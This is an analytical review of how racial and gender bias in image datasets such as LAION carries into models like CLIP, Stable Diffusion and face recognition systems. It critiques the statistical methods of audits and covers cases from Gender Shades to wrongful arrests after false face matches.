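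None of this shows how much of the +206% comes from news. An auditor could find out by repeating the count without news sites, since LAION lists each picture's web address. Comparing individual words would also help, because if "shoplifter" rose as much as "terrorist", war reporting could not be the main explanation. The right repair depends on the source. If the association comes from accurate reports, deleting abusive captions would do little, but adding everyday pictures could weaken it.

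### Why a small margin of error is not enough

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of ±0.51 percentage points for their estimates. It comes from the standard formula for a random sample of n faces, in which a share p has a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

They used the 37,331 faces from the English part, the smaller half of their sample, and set p to 0.5, which gives the widest margin of error. The formula covers only sampling error. It assumes that every face is labeled correctly, so a program that labeled every tanned person Latino would have the same margin of error as one that made no mistakes.

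An auditor who knows how often the classifier makes mistakes can correct for them. Let s be the share of White people whom it labels White, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly labels White. The measured White share q is then a mixture of correct and incorrect labels, $q = ps + (1-p)f$, where p is the true share. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The table applies this to a measured share of 55%, using assumed error rates.

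| White people labelled White (s) | Others labelled White (f) | Corrected White share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 55.6% |
| 93% | 20% | 47.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 66.7% |

The corrected shares differ by almost 19 points, although none of these error rates is implausible. In the first case, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so the measured share is almost right despite thousands of wrong labels.

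Classifier errors distort estimates for small groups more. Suppose a classifier recognises only a quarter of Latino people, roughly FairFace's rate on new pictures, and labels 4% of a sample Latino. If it also wrongly labels 2% of everyone else Latino, the true share is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.25 − 0.02), or 8.7%. If the rate of false labels is 4%, the true share is zero. Without knowing that rate very precisely, an auditor cannot tell whether the dataset is almost 9% Latino or has no Latino people at all.

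Auditors have to measure a classifier's error rates against human labels on the dataset itself, because a classifier that does well on clear portraits may do badly on blurred web pictures. To measure a 10% rate of false White labels to within 2 points, they would need human labels for about 860 randomly chosen people who are not White. Most research teams can afford this, though even careful annotators often disagree about race. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues instead compared two programs, which is a weaker check because, as the researchers acknowledge, both programs may make the same mistakes.

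### Sexual and hateful content

Soon after LAION-400M was released, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tried its search page. Searches for words such as "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Latina" returned images from pornographic websites. The search page used CLIP to choose results, so CLIP may have contributed to the problem. They therefore also searched the captions directly for a given word and counted how many of the matching entries had a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or web address.

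| Word in the caption | Captions | With a sexual term | Share of those that LAION had marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that LAION's safety labels were unreliable. The word search may also have counted too many captions, since "hot" appears in captions about food, and in "photo" if the search included parts of words. The researchers gave no comparison figure for all captions or for a word such as "Swedish", so the table cannot show how much more often the dataset sexualises South Asian women and Latinas than others. But the search results clearly show that ordinary ethnic terms led to pornography.

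They also showed how the CLIP filter could let through racist captions. When paired with an official portrait of Barack Obama, a caption that accurately described him as a former president scored below LAION's threshold of 0.3, while one that called him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen.

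*Into the LAION's Den* tested whether a larger dataset contains a higher share of hateful text. Birhane and colleagues took 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A program rated how likely each caption was to be hateful, to target a person or group, or to be aggressive. The hate content rate is the percentage of captions with at least one rating above 0.5.

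The program flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a relative rise of about 15%, or 46 more captions in every 100,000. Birhane and colleagues report a deliberately cautious rise of 12%, which compares the top of the smaller dataset's 95% interval (0.304%) with the bottom of the larger one's (0.341%). Even on that comparison, the program flagged a higher share of captions in the larger dataset.

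Size may not be the cause. LAION's builders used a looser CLIP threshold for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues suspect the builders also drew on worse parts of Common Crawl. Two datasets are too few to separate these explanations. Collecting more pages of the same kind, with the same filter, would probably not change the share.

The rates are uncertain for the same reason as the racial counts. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, these mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.2%, two-thirds of the total for LAION-400M. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable if the program makes such mistakes equally often in both. The rate also does not measure racism specifically. The program is designed to detect hatred of women as well as of immigrants, and when Girrbach and colleagues ran it on all of LAION-400M, many of the captions with high scores were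 pornographic.

LAION's safety classifier rates only images. After Birhane and colleagues removed the images it rated as probably unsafe, 0.24% of the remaining captions were still probably hateful, and some described sexual violence although the picture was inoffensive. The researchers recommend checking images and text together, and publishing the scores so that users can choose their own thresholds, such as a stricter one for a model that will illustrate children's books.

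### Shortcuts in medical datasets

Counting people can miss cases where a model uses race, or something linked to it, as a shortcut to the label. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each attribute, such as skin colour or hospital department, the test measures how strongly the attribute is related to the label (utility) and how easily a model can infer it from the data (detectability). An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both.

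One audit examined 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 and a detectability of 0.424, so a model could partly infer it from a picture but would gain almost nothing by using it to predict the label. The year of the picture had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, which made it a much likelier shortcut, perhaps because different clinics and cameras supplied the pictures in different years.

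A dataset with a utility of zero can still be unfair. It could contain almost no images of dark skin, and a model trained on it could miss cancers in Black patients. An auditor therefore also needs to count the images from each group.

An apparently neutral attribute can also stand in for race. Experts labelled medical records for stigmatising language, and in two of three tasks the label was more closely related to the hospital department than to race. But about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black, so a model that learned to recognise the department could still treat Black and white patients differently.

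### Data that outsiders cannot audit

Researchers know about these faults in LAION because its makers published it, partly as an open substitute for the dataset used to train CLIP. OpenAI never released that dataset, and some of what outsiders know about its captions comes from a GitHub reply by one of its creators. Google also withheld the training data for its image models ALIGN, Imagen and Parti, and the developers of today's leading commercial models do not release theirs either.

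Outsiders can test how models trained on private datasets behave, but they cannot count the people in the training pictures or search the captions for words about crime. They therefore cannot say whether these datasets are better or worse than LAION. A company could publish counts of people by group without releasing any images, but Birhane and colleagues argue that companies' audits of their own datasets are less credible than independent ones.

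Auditing even an open dataset is expensive and unpleasant. LAION-2B-en alone takes up 6.2 terabytes. Birhane and colleagues reported nausea and headaches from looking through violent and pornographic images, and they did this work away from their offices so that coworkers would not see the images.

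## Testing whether the bias passes from the data to the model

An audit showing that a dataset links Middle Eastern people with crime does not show that a model trained on it makes the same link. On 20 June 2020, a Twitter user gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University researchers that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and got back a white man. The result led to a public argument over how much of a model's bias comes from its data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a face generator trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of mostly white faces, and LeCun predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset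 bias."

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange. LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause, and listed four others: the features a system uses, its architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it. He still considered data the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features from raw pictures instead of using features designed by engineers. He wrote that the most efficient remedy was to show the model every category equally often during training. One critic pointed out that this remedy is itself a choice of algorithm. Synced (2020) reported that LeCun left Twitter soon afterwards.

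Gebru was writing about harm, which also depends on who uses a system and for what, so experiments on a trained model cannot settle her argument. They can test LeCun's narrower claim that the racial mix of the data determines the racial mix of the output.

### Two ways to test the link

Researchers can measure how often many concepts, such as "nurse" and "sailor", appear with a group in the training data and how strongly a single model links each concept with that group, then correlate the two. This works with existing models and gives thousands of data points, but the correlation can have another cause. If part of the model was trained earlier on different data with the same stereotypes, the correlation would appear even if the dataset under study had contributed nothing.

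The alternative is to compare models that differ only in their data. Any difference in their behavior, beyond random variation, must then come from the data. Training a large model costs more than most university teams can afford, so they usually compare models that others have published, which tend to differ in other ways.

### Face generators trained on different racial mixes

Small face generators take little enough compute to train that researchers can run controlled experiments on them. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) used a later version of the kind of generator behind PULSE. They drew three sets of 12,000 faces from FairFace: one 80% Black and 20% white, one half and half, and one 20% Black and 80% white. They trained the same generator on each set and had Mechanical Turk workers label 1,000 of the faces it produced. Each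 time, the racial mix of the output matched that of the training set within the margin of error. LeCun's prediction about Senegal therefore looks right, at least for the generator.

But developers usually adjust such a generator. It makes each face from a random list of numbers, and a common setting called truncation moves that list towards the average, which gives cleaner but more typical faces. In a sample of Flickr-Faces-HQ, 69% of the faces were white and 4% were Black. A generator trained on that collection also produced 4% Black faces without truncation, but 0% at a truncation level of 0.5. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces instead. Truncation increases the share of whichever group is already the majority, so the loss of Black faces required both an unbalanced dataset and the developer's choice to use truncation.

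Developers use truncation because people prefer the results, and the workers in this study preferred them too. The workers also tended to rate faces as more realistic when the generator had been trained on more white people. However, they also rated real photographs of white people higher than real photographs of Black people, and the three generators scored almost the same on a standard automatic measure of quality. The preference may therefore come from the workers or the photographs. Either way, a developer who adjusts the settings to please human raters could remove a minority from the output without changing the training data.

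PULSE added a search through the generator's possible faces for one that matches the blurred picture. According to a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann started the search from different random points and got more non-white faces from the same generator and the same picture of Obama. The generator could produce such faces, but PULSE's search had not found them.

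### Predicting CLIP's gender bias from LAION

Girrbach and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the link for models trained on web data, correlating their annotations of LAION-400M with the models' behaviour. From a list of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", they kept the 2,261 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men.

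The correlation between the two measures was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures of people the team used to test CLIP. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line predicts from the other, and was 0.57 to 0.71. The team also had two versions of Stable Diffusion draw at least 100 pictures for each word. Comparing the share of women in these pictures with the share in LAION gave an R² of about 0.64. Overall, the team reports that the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias.

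R² measures whether the same words lean towards the same gender in the data and in the model, and it would not change if the model doubled every association it found in the data. The result therefore does not mean that the data causes 60 to 70% of the bias and the algorithm causes the rest. The unexplained part may also come from the data, for example through words that seldom appear with words for women but often appear beside other words that do.

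The Stable Diffusion result has a further weakness because those models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M. They also process prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. LeCun acknowledged this problem in 2020, writing that anyone who builds on another team's trained model inherits its biases.

Girrbach and colleagues call their results for race inconclusive because too few of the concepts appeared with people who are not white. If 2% of the people in the dataset were Southeast Asian, a word with 100 captions would have about two pictures of Southeast Asian people, but by chance it could easily have none or four. Errors of that size would hide most of the correlation even if the model copied the data perfectly. The result is therefore not evidence that models don't pick up racial bias, and it leaves open whether CLIP learned the strong association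 between Middle Eastern people and crime words that the same team found in the captions.

Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, looked for individual stereotypes in both a model and training data. They tested CLIP with prompts built from 374 words, covering ten types of bias, and examined which faces it retrieved. For examples of the biases they found, they identified the same stereotypes in a dataset used to train CLIP models. Because these examples were chosen from biases the model had already shown, they cannot show how often a stereotype in the data does not reach the model.

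### What predicts bias across 131 CLIP models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 published CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Their test measures whether a model places one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. For a name or face w, with pleasant items A and unpleasant items B, they computed

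$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

They then compared two groups X and Y, such as white and Black Americans:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

If s averages 0.03 for white names and 0.01 for Black names, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then d is 0.5. A positive d means that the model favours white people.

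The team ran 26 such tests on every model and used regression to find which features of a model were associated with higher scores. The choice of dataset mattered most, while architecture, parameter count and dataset size had no significant effect. Compared with models trained on Conceptual Captions 12M, those trained on LAION scored 0.33 higher, and those trained on DFN, a collection that a neural network had selected to improve accuracy, scored 0.61 higher. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to raise accuracy tend to worsen bias.

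The first finding is more convincing than the second. The 26 tests cover race, gender and age, but also flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. Models that scored higher on those non-human tests were usually more accurate, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82. Reflecting people's preference for flowers over insects is not a flaw in a model, so part of DFN's high score may reflect better models. The comparison with Conceptual Captions is also unusual, because that dataset's builders replaced people's names with the word "person", and some of the tests use names.

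The regression pooled all the tests, so its result is not specific to race. The average racial effect favoured Black people when the team compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, but it favoured white people when they used only words or only pictures. A model's racial bias can therefore seem to change direction with the type of test.

### The "criminal" test

Tests with controlled faces give clearer evidence about race. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen and Knott (2024) used artificial faces in which they could change race, gender, age, expression, lighting or pose separately. Race systematically affected how CLIP matched the faces with descriptions of people, and the most extreme values were for Black women. Facial expression affected the matching more than age did, and lighting affected it about as much as age. If the white people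 in a study's images smile more, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of smiling for racial bias.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, avoided that problem by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured had consented, been paid and stated their own race. They all wore the same grey T-shirt and kept a neutral expression. The team tested 14 published CLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on the 2 billion English pairs of LAION-2B. Each model had to match every portrait with one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person.

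The large model labelled Black men "criminal" 65 percentage points more often with the larger dataset than with the smaller one, and Latino men 69 points more often. For smaller models, the rates fell by 20 and 47 points respectively, according to the paper's summary. The table shows how often two of the models labelled men "criminal".

| Men | Large model, 400M | Large model, 2B | Small model, 400M | Small model, 2B |
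|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.4% | 77.4% | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| Latino | 1.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 51.0% |
| White | 8.1% | 61.3% | 89.2% | 33.3% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 28.8% | 88.9% | 9.6% |

In the large model, the share of men labelled criminals rose almost as much for white men as for Black men, but the gap between them grew from 4 points to 16. In the small model, the share fell for men of every race after the dataset grew, yet the gap between Black and white men widened from 10 points to 46. The earlier gap could hardly have been wide, because the model had labelled almost every man a criminal. In a second small model, the gap narrowed slightly, from 26 points to 23. The share of Black men labelled criminals fell in both small models, so looking only at that figure would hide how much worse off they became relative to white men in the first.

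The choice of labels also affects the result. Only one of the eight, "human being", is acceptable for a person, and it may have scored lower because few websites caption a portrait that way. A front-facing photograph with a plain background and a blank expression also resembles a police photograph, which a model could have learned to associate with the word "criminal". This style could explain high rates for everyone, but it explains the gaps between groups less well, because all the portraits share it.

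In the large model, "criminal" mostly replaced another insulting label. For Black men, it rose by 63 points in the paper's breakdown by label, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" barely changed. "Human being" fell most for White women, by 56 points, so a study that counted every insulting label equally would have found that the larger dataset harmed them most.

The text of *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* contradicts itself about the animal labels, saying both that their scores were close to zero and that the models chose them instead of "human being". Its charts support the first statement. Across the three pairs of models, the scores for the ape labels changed in only three groups, falling by the equivalent of one portrait in each.

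Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse their results. They defend the test as standard because OpenAI used the other seven labels when it examined CLIP for bias. Repeating the test with "man", "woman" and "passport photograph" on the list would show how much the results depend on the wording of the labels.

Even with a perfect list of labels, the experiment would not isolate the effect of dataset size. Only three of the model designs were available in versions trained on both datasets, and only one of those was large, so the finding about large models comes from a single design. The versions also differed in batch size and length of training, which Birhane and colleagues think probably mattered, and LAION-2B had a looser caption filter than LAION-400M. The experiment gives good evidence that some CLIP models treat Black men worse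 than white men, but only weak evidence that this happened because the dataset grew.

### Larger datasets and more selective ones

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether 194 models rely on misleading clues, and reached a more favourable view of large datasets. In one test, models had to recognise blond hair on celebrities, which is harder when the celebrity is a man because most blond celebrities in the collection are women. In the other, they had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, might point to the wrong answer. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever combination of correct answer and clues the model handled worst.

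The table gives the rank correlation of three test scores with the size of the model and of its training dataset.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Hair, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Dataset size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Bigger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better at ignoring several misleading clues at once. Models trained on more data did better on all three tests, and selecting the data helped too. On the car test, models trained on a carefully selected collection of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% for the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to selection, but the two averages cover different model designs. In seven sets of models that differed only in their data, those trained on selected or larger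 datasets again tended to do better.

This can be consistent with the finding that filtering worsens bias, because the two studies measured different things. Models trained on DFN had the strongest associations in the tests by Ghate and colleagues, while in the newer study, those trained on the largest version of DFN were the best at recognising hair colour in the worst-served group. A model may identify a blond man correctly and still associate men less strongly than women with pleasant words. A builder who wants fewer recognition errors should therefore consider a selective filter, and then test separately for stereotypes. Neither task in the newer study involved race, so its results don't show whether more data would have reduced the "criminal" labels.

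### CLIP in other languages

Adding captions in other languages improves recognition of places and household objects outside the West, but it does not necessarily reduce stereotypes about people. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages on about 11,000 FairFace portraits balanced by race and gender. Two of the models kept CLIP's image network and replaced only the network that reads text, so any change in their behaviour had to come from the new text network. The team concluded that all three models had stronger gender bias than their English-only counterparts.

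The direction of that finding is uncertain because the figures conflict. For one model in English, the text gives 2.58 as the score for the link between gender and crime, but the table of results by language gives it as the score for race and crime. The measure is also unstable. It divides the difference between two groups' cosine similarities by one of those similarities, so values of 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 1, while 0.011 and 0.001, an equal gap, give a score of 10. This may be why the same table lists a race-and-crime score of 0.13 for that model in Spanish and 17.27 in Finnish, for the same portraits. The audit gives builders no reason to assume that multilingual models are fairer, but it does not establish that they are worse.

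### Whether models amplify the bias

A model amplifies bias if its output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this for gender in 62 occupations. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with the LAION pictures whose captions named the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures, then

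$$\text{amplification} = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

About 25% of the engineers in the training pictures were women, compared with only 10% of those that Stable Diffusion generated. The share of women was therefore 25 percentage points below an even split in the training pictures and 40 points below in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all occupations was 12.57 points.

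Much of this came from an unfair comparison. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions included a gender word for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

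Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were more alike.

| What they compared with the generated pictures | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.35 points |
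| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many of those prompts state the person's gender, which the model then follows. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05 points. Stable Diffusion thus mostly reproduced the bias in its data and amplified it slightly, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A user who types "engineer" may still get nine men out of ten. The result suggests that rewriting the training captions to resemble the short prompts people use could reduce the bias.

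The study did not cover race, where the same problem could arise. If web pages mention an engineer's race mainly when the engineer is not white, the pictures captioned simply "engineer" will show a higher share of white people than the full set of engineer pictures. A generator that copied the racial mix of those pictures faithfully would then appear to amplify racial bias. Researchers who measure racial amplification need to check the captions for racial words first.

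Amplification also depends on how a user runs the model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied only the settings of trained image generators. One setting, guidance, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In experiments on deliberately biased datasets, low guidance could make the output less biased than the training data. High guidance made it more biased, probably because high guidance pushes pictures towards the typical example of a category. Truncation had a similar effect on Black faces.

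The number of steps the generator uses to remove noise from a picture also affected the bias. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% across the settings they tested. As they added steps, picture quality soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising. A developer could avoid some of this extra bias by using fewer steps, with little loss of quality, but even the least biased setting produced only about one woman in every twenty lawyers.

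## Tracing the effects on minority groups

Companies rarely disclose the data they used to train a product, so researchers who find that it works poorly for a minority group usually have to infer whether the data is the cause. If the errors decrease when developers add pictures of that group to the training data, the original data was probably the cause. If the errors occur only in badly lit photographs, the camera is a more likely cause. If they depend on a setting the customer chose, the cause is more likely to be how people use the product.

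### Gender Shades and the 2019 re-audit

Before 2018, developers tested face-analysis software mainly on collections with few dark-skinned people. By one estimate, 83.5% of the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of celebrity photographs, were white. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, two newer test collections. The US government had designed IJB-A to be geographically diverse, but darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of it. Because these collections were used for testing, their make-up shows what companies could overlook, but not what the software had learned from.

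Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type, and 46.4% fell into the three darker types. The researchers then used the portraits to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. The last column gives their new figures for darker-skinned women.

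| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The widely quoted contrast between 34.7% and 0.8% compares IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women with Face++'s rate for lighter-skinned men. The gap between these two groups was about the same size within IBM's program alone. The programs classified faces by gender and did not identify individuals, so the figures are not error rates for face recognition.

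Differences between the photographs do not explain the result. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, but South Africa's were consistent in lighting and pose and included both light- and dark-skinned members. On those portraits alone, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. When Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM later altered the skin tone in photographs, the classifications changed little.

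The vendors did not disclose their training data, but the re-audit offers some evidence about it. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, with attention to skin tone, and improved the classifier, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%. The companies named in the first audit did better, which suggests that the problem was fixable once a company looked for it. Those companies may also have tuned their programs to this benchmark.

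These figures are out of date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender labels.

### The "gorilla" label in Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. Wired reported in 2018 that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, even when a user had uploaded pictures of those animals. The New York Times found in 2023 that searches for gorillas still returned nothing.

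Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had included too few photographs of Black people in the training data. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, and poor contrast in the photographs may also have contributed to the error. Google's repair shows only that the company did not trust its classifier to use the word correctly. In the controlled tests of CLIP described earlier, ape labels scored close to zero for people of every race.

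### False matches in face recognition

Face-recognition software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, which is the more dangerous error when police are looking for a suspect.

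The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, regularly tests face recognition software. NIST's *FRTE Demographic Effects* attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False positives differ between groups even in excellent pictures, and NIST says a possible reason is that the training data contain too few examples of some groups.

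In its 2019 report, NIST found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but a number of algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Chinese companies probably train on more East Asian faces, so this is good evidence that training data affects these rates. It is not proof, because NIST did not examine the training data and the companies may also have tuned their algorithms for local customers.

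The disparity persists in newer software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests in which algorithms searched a database of about 350,000 people for people who were not in it. One algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. Another falsely matched West African women 19 times as often as the European group, while a third kept every group's false match rate within three times the European rate.

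Part of the 200-fold disparity reflects the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of similar people enrolled, this difference accounts for a factor of 3.4 and leaves a disparity of roughly 60-fold. The same adjustment raises the disparity for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the database held only 10,675 of them.

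Even a very low error rate matters in a large search. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, and the software makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

NIST gives the example of a casino with a watch list of 500 cheats and a false-match rate of one in a million. About one innocent visitor in 2,000 would trigger an alarm, or five people a day if 10,000 visit daily. If the rate were 50 times higher for one ethnic group, and everyone on the list belonged to that group, about one in 40 innocent visitors from that group would trigger an alarm.

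Age and sex add to the effect of origin. At the same threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. An operator normally uses one threshold for everyone, and the developer may have chosen it by testing mostly one population. NIST recommends setting it for the group with the most false positives, which protects that group but makes the software miss more genuine matches.

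NIST attributes the disparity to developers not training on diverse data and not training their algorithms to equalise false positives. Experiments also support a role for data, but equal representation does not guarantee equal error rates. In 2021 Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues trained face-recognition models on different racial mixes and found less bias after training only on African faces than after training on a balanced set.

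Critics object that NIST's portraits are much clearer than pictures from street cameras. NIST replies that false positives differ between groups even when the pictures are good, and that poor quality may increase or reduce the difference, depending on the algorithm. The tests therefore establish that there is a disparity, but not how large it is for a particular shop or police force.

### Wrongful arrests

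The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, as of March 2026. Most of the people arrested in the known cases are Black. The true number may be higher, because defendants do not always learn that the police used face recognition software.

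The first case to become public was that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had searched a state database for a match to a blurry frame from the shop's video, and the search returned his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

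A line-up of this kind adds little evidence. The software selected Williams because he resembled the thief, so a witness who sees the same resemblance is mostly confirming the software's match. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to stop making arrests based solely on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

Police also ignored evidence that should have cleared Porcha Woodruff. She was eight months pregnant when Detroit officers held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software.

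The usual police facial recognition search makes false matches inevitable. NIST explains that police systems have traditionally returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, with no minimum similarity score. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, whatever data the algorithm was trained on. Racial disparities in false matches can then come from whose photographs are in the database and whom the police search for. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation of 100 police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be subject to such searches.

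Training data could still contribute, because an algorithm that is poor at telling Black faces apart is more likely to rank a stranger above the culprit. To measure this contribution, researchers would need the number of searches and false leads for each race, which they cannot determine from nine arrests.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter entered. The system produced thousands of false matches, and in one case staff searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the regulator noted higher false-positive rates in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. That matches NIST's findings. But the regulator also faulted Rite Aid for using poor pictures and failing to test the system, so how much the training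 data contributed is unknown.

### Generated images of people and countries

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion with ordinary prompts. Prompts for attractive people produced images that presented whiteness as the ideal, and prompts for everyday objects produced American versions. Asking for the opposite of a stereotype did not reliably remove it.

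In *Stable Bias* (2023), Sasha Luccioni and colleagues compared about 96,000 images from DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated reference portraits with prompts that named an ethnicity and gender, then grouped these by visual similarity. They checked which groups the pictures for each occupation resembled, rather than assigning a race to the invented people. All three systems underrepresented marginalised groups compared with US employment figures, but to different degrees.

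Newer generators still show strong national stereotypes. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 160,000 pictures of ten ordinary things in 16 countries. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each picture's apparent wealth and state of repair from 1 to 5. Its wealth ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown, though this comparison included no Nigerians or Turks.

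| Countries | Wealth | State of repair |
|---|---|---|
| India, Nigeria and Colombia | 2.31 | 3.34 |
| Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK | 3.53 | 4.30 |

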